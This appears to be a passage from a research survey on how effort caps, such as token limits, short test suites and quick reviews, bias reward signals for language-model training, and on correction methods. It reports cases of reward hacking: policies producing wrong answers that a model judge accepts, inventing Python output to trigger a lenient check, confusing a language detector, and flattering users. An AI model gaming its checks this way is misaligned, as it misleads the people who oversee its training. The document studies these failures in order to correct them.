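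Their coding experiment had a cap of 32,768 tokens. With no masking, the reward collapsed repeatedly. With masking for both the policy and the critic, the reward on finished answers improved, but the share of unfinished answers approached 100%. Masking for the policy alone was the most stable and gave the highest overall reward, though unfinished answers still spiked late in training. With policy-only masking, the critic's predictions include the penalty for not finishing, which gives the policy some reason to finish.

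In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) mask only a random share of the unfinished answers and never mask those that end in repetition. In their coding experiments, this was more stable than masking all or none. *VL Norm* (2025) found that neither masking nor DAPO's length penalty was effective on Countdown, a number puzzle. Masking produced the longest answers, and the penalty produced the shortest.

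### What happens after the cap is lifted

A policy can keep behaving as if a cap were there after it has been removed. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (*Budget Internalization*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens and no reward for unfinished answers. They then tested it on 60 AIME problems under several limits.

| Token limit in the test | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
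|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Someone who tested only at 8,000 tokens would see a gain of 41 points and miss the loss of 22 points at 64,000. Two other model families showed the same reversal. In a related run with a cap of 4,000 tokens, the average answer under the 64,000-token limit shrank from about 27,000 tokens to 5,000. Making that model continue after it had finished didn't change its accuracy on AIME at the highest limit, so stopping too soon wasn't the whole problem.

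Several comparisons suggest that the cut-off answers are the cause. Training on easier problems, which need less reasoning, reduced the drop at 64,000 tokens to 7 points, but also gave a smaller gain at 8,000. Training the model to imitate artificially shortened solutions produced the same effect, while imitating naturally short ones did not. Letting the model give a brief final answer after it ran out of tokens removed most of the drop and most of the gain.

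The damage was smaller on other tasks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a model trained with the 8,000-token cap scored 2.2 points below the original at the highest limit and used less than half as many tokens. Much of the original's extra reasoning on these questions was apparently unnecessary.

Skywork's results were also milder. After training with a cap of 8,000 tokens, its model kept about the same AIME accuracy at 32,000 tokens, and its answers grew longer again when the researchers raised the cap. One likely reason is that its cap was less severe. Roughly 40% of the Skywork starting model's training answers ran over 8,000 tokens, compared with 95% of the AIME answers from Zavidnyi and colleagues' starting model, although the two figures come from different problems.

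### Model judges

Language models can also serve as automatic checks, but Egashira and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that model judges often have high false-positive rates. In one study they describe, a model judge was more accurate than a rule-based checker on a fixed set of answers, but training against it gave worse results because the policy learned to exploit it.

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, observed this in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, 7 × 3 − 2 is a solution. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from the verdicts of a judge, which was an unchanging copy of itself, while a separate program checked whether the answers were correct. The researchers tried four sets of instructions for the judge.

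Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under all four sets of instructions, so an audit at that point would have passed all four versions of the judge. Under three of the sets, the policy then learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the judge's scores diverged from the true ones. Under the fourth and most explicit set, the two scores stayed close, and the policy gained about 20 percentage points, similar to its gain when the program supplied the reward.

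On simple integration problems, the same model's verdicts had false-positive and false-negative rates of around 10% each. The false-positive rate rose gradually during training, but the policy kept improving. Some of those false positives may have been correct answers in a format that the checking program couldn't read.

A judge can be useful even if it is worse at the task than the policy. In another experiment, GPT-4o judged answers from a model with stronger reasoning. On problems from the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university calculus contest, GPT-4o scored 42% and the other model scored 50%. After training on GPT-4o's verdicts, that model averaged 67%. Checking an integral is easier than finding one, because the judge can differentiate the answer and compare the result with the original function. A judge's own exam score is therefore weak evidence of the quality of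 its verdicts.

The exam has only 20 problems, and the 67% is a comparison with the model before training, so we can't tell how much better an exact checker would have done. The experiments varied the judge's model and instructions but not how much it could write before each verdict, so they don't show whether more reasoning would have prevented the false positives or whether the judge lacked the ability to spot them.

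### False negatives that delay training and false positives that stop it

Egashira and colleagues tested how different errors in a check affect training. They trained two models to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program compared each answer with the correct one, and the researchers deliberately corrupted its verdicts in various ways. Training ran for 500 steps, with 256 answers per step, and the researchers then measured true accuracy on 500 new questions.

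| Error in the check during training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
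| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed training. When the check rejected answers with a certain formula marker, the models learned to leave the marker out and then improved almost as usual.

Systematic false positives did much more harm. With the check that accepted approximate answers, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. When all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy stopped improving but didn't fall, because aiming for an approximate answer is compatible with getting the exact one.

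The word "python" led to a collapse because the models began writing Python-like code and inventing its output. "Certainly" did less damage because a model can open with it and still do the sum correctly. To measure this difference, the researchers define the *conditional advantage* of a pattern $t$ as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the pattern and $A^*$ is the advantage that an exact check would give. In tests with many three-token phrases, rewarding common phrases with a negative $C$ tended to cause a collapse, while those with a positive $C$ tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative $C$ faded away during training and did little harm.

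By analogy, a short test suite could either halt the policy's progress or make the policy worse. Progress might only halt if the suite rewards programs that handle ordinary inputs but fail on rare ones, because these programs are close to correct. The policy could get worse if the suite rewards programs that print the expected outputs for a few known tests instead of computing them. The experiments used only arithmetic and rewarded the policy directly, without a reward model.

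The check's error rate at the start of training did not predict the result. When the researchers accepted approximate answers on only one side of the truth, the check made fewer errors than the two-sided version, but training turned out worse, especially for OLMo. Errors consistently in one direction pushed the models towards overestimates or underestimates. How reliably the error occurred also mattered. When the check passed answers containing "python" only half the time, the models no longer exploited the word and training was nearly normal.

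Using the exact check on one step in ten undid most of the harm in the plateau cases but only slowed the collapse. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse.

Models could still learn even when a check had an extreme false negative rate. One check rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. Both then improved at the sums. This was possible because a sum can be answered correctly in any language. If a check rejects every answer to some kind of question, those questions provide no useful training signal. A tight token cap comes close to this on problems that need long reasoning, because the model can avoid the false negative only by reasoning less.

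## Correction methods and what each assumes

In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, an exact check on one training step in ten undid most of the harm in the milder cases. An exact arithmetic check takes very little time or compute, but people usually cap labelling effort because full effort takes too much. A correction for capped labels therefore needs another source of information about what lies beyond the cap, which can be an assumption about the shape of the data, a few full-effort labels, information already in the model, or a helper who finds flaws faster than the labeller. Some corrections suit only one kind of label, such as adjusting rollout labels for the completer's ability, delaying ratings until the outcome is known, or masking cut-off answers. Others apply more widely, but researchers have tried few of them on reward models.

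### Treating a time-out as a bound

The *censored likelihood* uses a label such as "more than 10" as it stands, without replacing it with a number. The model predicts a probability distribution for each case instead of a single number, and training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{\text{finished}} \log f(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \sum_{\text{capped}} \log\bigl(1 - F(C_i \mid x_i)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the predicted density, $F$ is the predicted probability that the cost is at most a given value, $y_i$ is the cost of a finished case and $C_i$ is the cap on an unfinished one. Finished cases pull the distribution towards their observed cost. Capped cases only push probability above the cap. When the distribution is a bell curve, this is the *Tobit loss*.

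Suppose the cap is 10 and the model predicts a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. For a capped case, the loss is 1.84 if the predicted mean is 8, 0.69 if it is 10, and 0.17 if it is 12. Squared error with the cap recorded as the label would favour 10 over 12.

The four problems from earlier have true costs of 4, 8, 12 and 16, which average 10. Recording the two costs above the cap as 10 lowered the average to 8. A bell curve fitted by censored likelihood has a mean of 9.7, although the fit uses neither the 12 nor the 16. This estimate is close to the true average because these four costs happen to suit a bell curve. If the last problem cost 160 instead of 16, the capped data and the estimate would be the same, but the true average would be 46.

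Schmee and Hahn proposed an alternative in 1979 that works with almost any prediction method:

1. Fit a model to the data, with each capped case recorded at the cap.
2. Replace each capped value with the average of the part of its predicted bell curve that lies above the cap.
3. Refit the model and repeat until the values settle.

On the four problems, the value filled in for the two capped cases rises from 10 to 11.4, then 12.0, then 12.3, and settles just below 12.7, which gives an overall average of 9.3. Part of the remaining error comes from giving both capped cases the same value, which makes the values look less spread out than they are. Hutter and colleagues adapted the method to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and changed the second step to draw a random value from above the cap. This keeps the trees' predictions for capped cases from being too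 similar.

Researchers tested these methods on solver runtimes by artificially capping the training data. With a single fixed cap, dropping the capped runs led to consistent underestimates, while recording the cap as the runtime gave good predictions up to the cap but not above it. The Schmee-Hahn methods were unbiased up to about twice the cap, which isn't far when runtimes vary by several orders of magnitude. Predictions of long runtimes were much better when the cap varied from problem to problem. This suggests that any labelling project could improve its results with little extra effort by giving a random minority of items a much higher limit.

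In *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations*, Eggensperger, Haase and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks with the Tobit loss. In one test, the networks learned mathematical functions from noisy samples in which many of the high values were capped. The table gives typical errors for two of the four functions, and lower is better.

| Function and amount of capping | Cap recorded as the value | Capped cases dropped | Schmee-Hahn | Tobit loss |
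|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, heavy | 62.6 | 33.6 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Branin, light | 24.6 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 8.2 |
| Camelback, heavy | 31.9 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 23.6 |
| Camelback, light | 15.3 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 |

On the other two functions, dropping the capped cases worked about as well as either correction. The Tobit loss also did best on real runtime data, with the smallest errors and the most accurate ranking of solver settings from fast to slow. Schmee-Hahn took five times as long to train because it refitted the networks five times.

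Where every nearby case is capped, the Tobit loss pushes predictions above the cap but doesn't limit how high they go. Its accuracy also depends on the assumed distribution. Eggensperger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the logarithm of the runtime because runtimes have long tails. In *Bayes DistNet*, Tuero and Buro (2021) used the same likelihood with this distribution and one other, and increased the share of capped runs. As that share rose, their Bayesian network, which averages over many possible settings of its weights, lost accuracy more slowly than a standard one and depended less on the chosen distribution.

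The likelihood also assumes that, for a given input, the cap is unrelated to the effort needed to finish the search. This assumption fails when a person abandons searches that look hopeless.

Corrections can also backfire. Tornede and colleagues report that Schmee-Hahn does not necessarily work better than simply recording the cap. In their work on choosing algorithms, they widened the confidence bounds of any algorithm that had timed out, to allow for the bias in its estimate. The bounds became so wide that the selector, which favors uncertain options, preferred algorithms that had timed out to those that had not.

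None of these studies trained a reward model, but the method should be easy to apply to labels from search. Tuero and Buro point out that positions a heuristic search has reached but not yet explored are also censored data. If the heuristic never overestimates, the label from a stopped search is a lower bound on the cost. In the grid puzzle, the one-move label of 4 would become "at least 4", which is consistent with the true cost of 6. These bounds also vary between positions, as the caps did in the more successful runtime experiments.

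Quality verdicts fit less neatly. "No flaw found in five minutes" is a censored observation of the time needed to find a flaw, but a sound program has no flaw to find. In the earlier example of 100 programs, of which 60 are sound, reviewers approve about 77 after 5 minutes, 67 after 20 and 62 after 50. Approvals level off near 60, which reveals roughly how many programs are sound. A batch of 77 sound programs and 23 with obvious flaws would produce much the same five-minute verdicts, so some labels have to come from a longer time limit.

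### One-sided updates

Chess programs produce many bounds as a by-product of saving time. The standard *alpha-beta* search abandons a move once it has proved that the move can't affect the final choice, and at that point it often knows only that a position is worth at least, or at most, a certain amount. Veness, Silver and colleagues (2009), in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, introduced TreeStrap, which trains an evaluation function on all the positions in the search tree. If the search has found only a bound, TreeStrap changes the evaluation only when it violates that bound. For a lower bound $b$ and a prediction $r$, the loss is

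$$\max(0,\; b - r)^2.$$

With a lower bound of 10, a prediction of 7 has a loss of 9 and a prediction of 14 has a loss of zero. This loss requires no assumption about the distribution of values, but it is also zero for a prediction of 10.1, so it gives no reason to prefer 14.

TreeStrap's evaluation function started from small random weights and learned from self-play. Meep, the program that used it, played at master level against people online. This is close to a test on a reward model, since an evaluation function scores positions and guides the choice of moves. But the bounds apply to the result of the depth-limited search, not to the position's true value, so the evaluation function still learns errors caused by the horizon effect.

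One-sided updates would also suit a search that returns the first route it finds, because the length of that route is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. If the search finds a route of length 10, recording the label as "at most 10" removes the error. But a model that predicts zero for every state satisfies every upper bound, so training also needs some exact labels or lower bounds.

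### Correcting an average with a few full-effort labels

When nobody can say which way a cap biases the labels, the most direct remedy is to relabel a random sample with full effort and measure the difference. Suppose reviewers have given 10,000 programs a quick label of 1 for good or 0 for bad, and the average is 0.70. A random sample of 200 gets full-effort labels as well. In that sample the quick labels average 0.72 and the full-effort labels average 0.60. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is

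$$0.70 + (0.60 - 0.72) = 0.58.$$

The answer isn't 0.60 because the sample happened to look slightly better than the full set, even to quick reviewers.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this approach *prediction-powered inference* and apply it to data from fields such as astronomy and the study of proteins. Its advantage is precision. If every disagreement in the sample is a wrong approval, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 from the 200 full-effort labels alone. Matching 2.3 without the quick labels would take about 440 full-effort labels. The gain shrinks as the quick labels get worse, because the standard error depends mostly on how much the difference between the two labels varies.

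*Doubly robust* estimation extends this to samples in which some items are more likely to get a full-effort label than others. If $c_i$ is the quick label, $q_i$ the full-effort label, $\pi_i$ the probability of buying one for item $i$, and $D_i$ is 1 if someone buys it and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[c_i + \frac{D_i}{\pi_i}\,(q_i - c_i)\Bigr].$$

An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times when it is selected. The estimate is correct on average if the selection probabilities are correct, or if the quick labels are unbiased for every kind of input. Labels made under an effort cap are usually biased for some kinds of input, so the correction depends on knowing the selection probabilities.

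The correction is too small if auditors give up on the slowest items. In the sample of 200 programs, quick reviewers wrongly approved 24. If the auditors skip 12 of those because the flaws take too long to find, the measured difference among the remaining 188 is 0.064 instead of 0.12. The correction then removes only about half of the bias, and people using the finished data can't detect the problem unless the auditors recorded what they skipped.

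### From an average to a reward model

Correcting the average barely helps a reward model, which needs a correction that depends on the input. In the earlier best-of-$n$ example, hurried reviewers gave sound programs an average of 0.70 and programs with a twenty-minute flaw an average of 0.78. Subtracting 0.12 from both gives 0.58 and 0.66, so the flawed programs still rank first.

One way to get this is to correct the training loss in the same way as the average. With squared error, the corrected loss is

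$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r(x_i)-c_i\bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl[\bigl(r(x_j)-q_j\bigr)^2-\bigl(r(x_j)-c_j\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where the second sum covers the $n$ items with both labels. For any fixed model, this equals the full-effort loss on average. But a flexible network can exploit it. Suppose the network can give each program its own score. For a program with a quick label of 1 and a full-effort label of 0, the lowest loss is then at

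$$c + \frac{N}{n}(q-c) = 1 - 50 = -49.$$

The network has to be simple enough, or training has to stop early enough, that it can't single out the 200 double-labelled programs.

A second approach is to train a small model to predict the difference between the quick and full-effort labels, then add its output to the reward. This avoids the extreme scores but needs enough examples of each kind of error. If only 2% of programs have slow flaws, a random sample of 200 will contain about four, and quick reviewers will have wrongly approved about three of those. Finding 100 programs with slow flaws by random sampling would take about 5,000 full-effort reviews, or more than 4,000 hours at fifty minutes each.

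Differences in checking time make this worse. For estimating an average, the best sampling rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the difference between the cheap and full-effort labels, divided by the square root of the time a check takes. If that standard deviation is 0.1 for simple programs, which take 5 minutes to check, and 0.4 for intricate ones, which take an hour, the intricate programs get checked only about 15% more often, although their cheap labels are far less reliable. That is efficient for estimating the average but poor for training a reward model, whose scores for intricate programs may decide what a policy learns. Shortening the full-effort checks doesn't help either. After twenty minutes, reviewers still miss 37% of twenty-minute flaws, so even a perfect correction would give programs with those flaws a score of 0.37 instead of 0.

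Full-effort labels are better spent on the outputs that the reward model ranks highest. In the best-of-$n$ example with 16 samples per batch, over 80% of the picked programs had a slow flaw, compared with 10% of all programs. Most published uses of these estimators concern averages and regression coefficients, so for now only calculations indicate how well they would work on reward models with effort-capped labels.

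### Telling the model how much effort went into a label

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, keep the flawed feedback and begin every training prompt with a sentence describing the evaluator. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any it trained on. They hope the model learns how its answers should depend on the evaluator and extends the pattern to this better one. They argue that accurately describing how feedback was produced is easier than producing accurate feedback.

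The first experiment concerned political balance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to imitate responses written from four perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. One version trained with no descriptions of the perspectives, one with correct descriptions, and one with randomly shuffled descriptions. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for opposite sides of an issue.

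| Model | Even-handed responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without descriptions | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with correct descriptions, then told the evaluator is unbiased | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Original model, with the same instruction | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The descriptions restored a little under half of the balance that the slanted training had removed. A Claude model graded the responses and a closely related model had written the training data, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not its precise size.

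In the second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ for accepting it, where $s$ measured how easily the evaluator was swayed. During training, $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and was given in the prompt as a percentage. In the test, the percentage in the prompt was 0%.

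Accuracy was 73.8% with correct descriptions, 51.5% with none and 48.4% with shuffled ones. Descriptions reduced the rate of wrongly accepted answers from 47.9% to 21.6%. But results varied greatly between runs. The model learned to use the description in six of the nine runs and kept agreeing with users in the other three.

The reward formula makes this test easier than it appears. Accepting a wrong answer gets less reward than rejecting it whenever $s$ is below 1, which was the case for half of the training examples. The model had already been rewarded for honesty under strict evaluators, and the test only required the same behaviour under a stricter one. Without descriptions, $s$ averaged 1, so honesty and flattery received the same reward on average. The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking performance at $s = 0.25$, which is outside the training range. This check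 requires some reliable answers.

An effort limit is harder to correct for than political bias. In the political experiment, "unbiased" lay between the progressive and conservative perspectives, whereas "unlimited time" lies beyond every label in a capped dataset. If every label took five minutes, the description never changes and the model can learn nothing from it. The time per label has to vary, preferably at random. When reviewers choose their own time, they spend longer on difficult programs, and the model might learn to associate long reviews with bad code.

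The method also relies on what the model has already learned. A 7-billion-parameter model can add one-digit numbers, so it only had to learn when to answer correctly. If a model can't recognise a flaw that takes twenty minutes to find, mentioning a patient reviewer in the prompt won't change that. Harris and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model may associate each description with real evaluators it has encountered and give less weight to a description of an ideal one.

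Both experiments trained policies, and neither description was about effort, but the idea should be easy to try on a reward model. Developers could review most programs for five minutes and a small random sample for an hour, then include the review time in the reward model's input during training. When using the model to score programs, they would always set the review time to one hour. They could then test whether the model gives lower scores to new programs with flaws that take a long time to find.

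### Using response times

Annotation software can easily record how long a person takes to choose between two answers. Psychologists often describe such choices with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option. If the strength of preference is $v$ and the threshold is $a$, then in suitable units

$$P(\text{choose the better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

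Strong preferences lead to fast choices. With a threshold of 1, people with a preference of 2 choose the better option 98.2% of the time, and people with a preference of 3 choose it 99.8% of the time. It would take many comparisons to tell these two apart by their choices alone. Their average choice times differ much more clearly, at 0.48 and 0.33.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applies this model to reward learning. For linear reward functions, it shows that the error when learning from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. Experiments on preferences between images support the theory.

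Using response times in a drift-diffusion model makes better use of each comparison, but it doesn't correct for hidden flaws. The model assumes that people choose slowly when the options are close in value, which fails when the decisive evidence takes a long time to find. Someone who needs twenty minutes to find a fatal flaw therefore appears nearly indifferent. A person who glances at tidy code and approves it at once appears to have a strong preference, so the method could increase the reward for superficial tidiness. A deadline complicates this further by cutting off the longest response times.

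### Giving the judge a critic or a checklist

Checking a suspected flaw usually takes less time than finding one. Suppose a flaw takes twenty minutes to find on average, but two minutes to confirm. A reviewer working alone for five minutes would miss it 78% of the time. If a critic points it out 70% of the time, and the reviewer searches as before the rest of the time, the miss rate falls to about 29% in the same five minutes.

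Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version of this with language models. A strong model, the proposer, answers a programming or logic problem. A critic then says whether it agrees and argues its case, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In *consultancy*, the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers.

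| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checks the answer itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
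| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

(The last column comes from reviews of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict.)

In the three successful pairings, judges with a critic approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often than judges without one, and rejected correct answers about as often. Labels that are too generous because nobody found the flaw need this kind of correction. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, mostly because the judge then did better without a critic.

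Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two failed pairings, so the study can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to fully separate these conditions from general ability. Both conditions are easy to measure on a small set of problems with known answers before a labelling project begins. The study measured the accuracy of the labels but did not train a reward model or policy on them. A policy trained with these labels might learn to produce flaws that both the judge and the critic miss.

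A cheaper method is a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria, each worth a number of points. The reward is the share of points that an answer earns. A reviewer who has to check whether a program handles an empty input will find that flaw quickly, even if it would have taken twenty minutes to notice unprompted. But a rubric helps only with the flaws its author thought of, and training does not penalize the others. Elasky and colleagues note that writing rubrics often requires human experts, whom the process was meant to do without. They left tasks graded by rubric to future work.

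### Why losses for random noise don't help

Many training losses are designed for wrong labels, and most assume that the mistakes are random. A simple version supposes that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. An item that deserves an average of $p$ then gets

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{\tilde p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

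Reviewers who spend five minutes on each of the 100 programs get about 17% of their verdicts wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.17$, the formula raises the score of programs with slow flaws from 0.78 to 0.92. It assumes that some of the few rejections were random errors, although every rejection in this example was correct.

A better version allows different error rates for sound and flawed programs. These reviewers never reject a sound program and approve 43% of flawed ones. Correcting for that lowers the score of programs with slow flaws to 0.61, still far above the correct value of 0. The formula applies the same error rate to all flawed programs, although reviewers miss far more slow flaws than quick ones. Only a separate error rate for each kind of flaw would fix the scores, and measuring those rates also requires full-effort labels.

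### When removing one bias feeds another

Developers often correct a reward model by finding a feature that it overrates, such as length, and subtracting a penalty for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can push the policy towards another feature that the reward model overrates. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an existing reward model with three strengths of length penalty, running each strength four times.

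| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so someone who checked only that and length would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It is less clear that the policy became more confident because the reward model overrates confidence. Expressions of doubt add words, so a length penalty would remove some of them anyway.

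Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the usual checks, which compare reward models on a fixed set of outputs, can't detect the problem. They construct four cases that differ only in the policy at the start of training. Every measurement on the fixed set is identical across the cases, including the true quality of each output. After training, one policy is simply better, one is better but has picked up a side effect, one has swapped one bias for another, and one has become worse through overcorrection.

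A fixed check on a length correction can mislead. One published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models then favoured shorter answers. For one model, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 3.6 points when answers were chosen using the corrected rewards.

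This matters for full-effort labels too, because a double-labelled sample is also a fixed set of outputs. Suppose a policy at first writes 60% sound programs, 38% with quick flaws and 2% with slow flaws, and quick reviewers overrate its programs by 0.05 on average. If training shifts the policy to half sound programs and half with slow flaws, the reviewers overrate its programs by 0.39 on average, and the original correction of 0.05 is far too small.

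Lamparth and colleagues propose training policies, or selecting outputs, with the original reward and again with the corrected one, then comparing true quality and other suspect features in the results. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and starting from two unrelated policies. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that they reviewed reported enough to rule out substitution. Even the full procedure can rule it out only for the features someone measured. For effort limits, the most useful measurement would be a full-effort review of outputs from the newly trained policy.

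| Kind of cap | Correction that fits | What has to be true | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search stopped before finding a solution | Censored likelihood, Schmee-Hahn or Tobit loss | Costs follow the assumed distribution, and the cap is unrelated to hidden difficulty | Solver runtimes and test functions |
| Search that yields only a bound | One-sided updates | The bound is valid, and other labels pin down the value | Chess evaluation functions |
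| Few rollouts per step | Adjusting for the completer's ability, or relabelling by a judge | The completer's success rate is known, or the judge recognises mistakes | Process reward models |
| Short test suite | Longer suite on a random sample, with a correction that depends on the input | The longer suite is reliable, and the sample covers each kind of flaw | Mostly averages in other fields |
| Limit on answer length | Partial or policy-only masking | Some penalty for not finishing remains | Policies and critics |
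| Quick human verdict | Random longer reviews, with review time as an input | The model can recognise slow flaws and extends the pattern correctly | Policies, with descriptions of slant and suggestibility instead of time |
| Quick model verdict | One critique before the verdict | The critic is better than the judge, and the judge checks its claims | Labels only |
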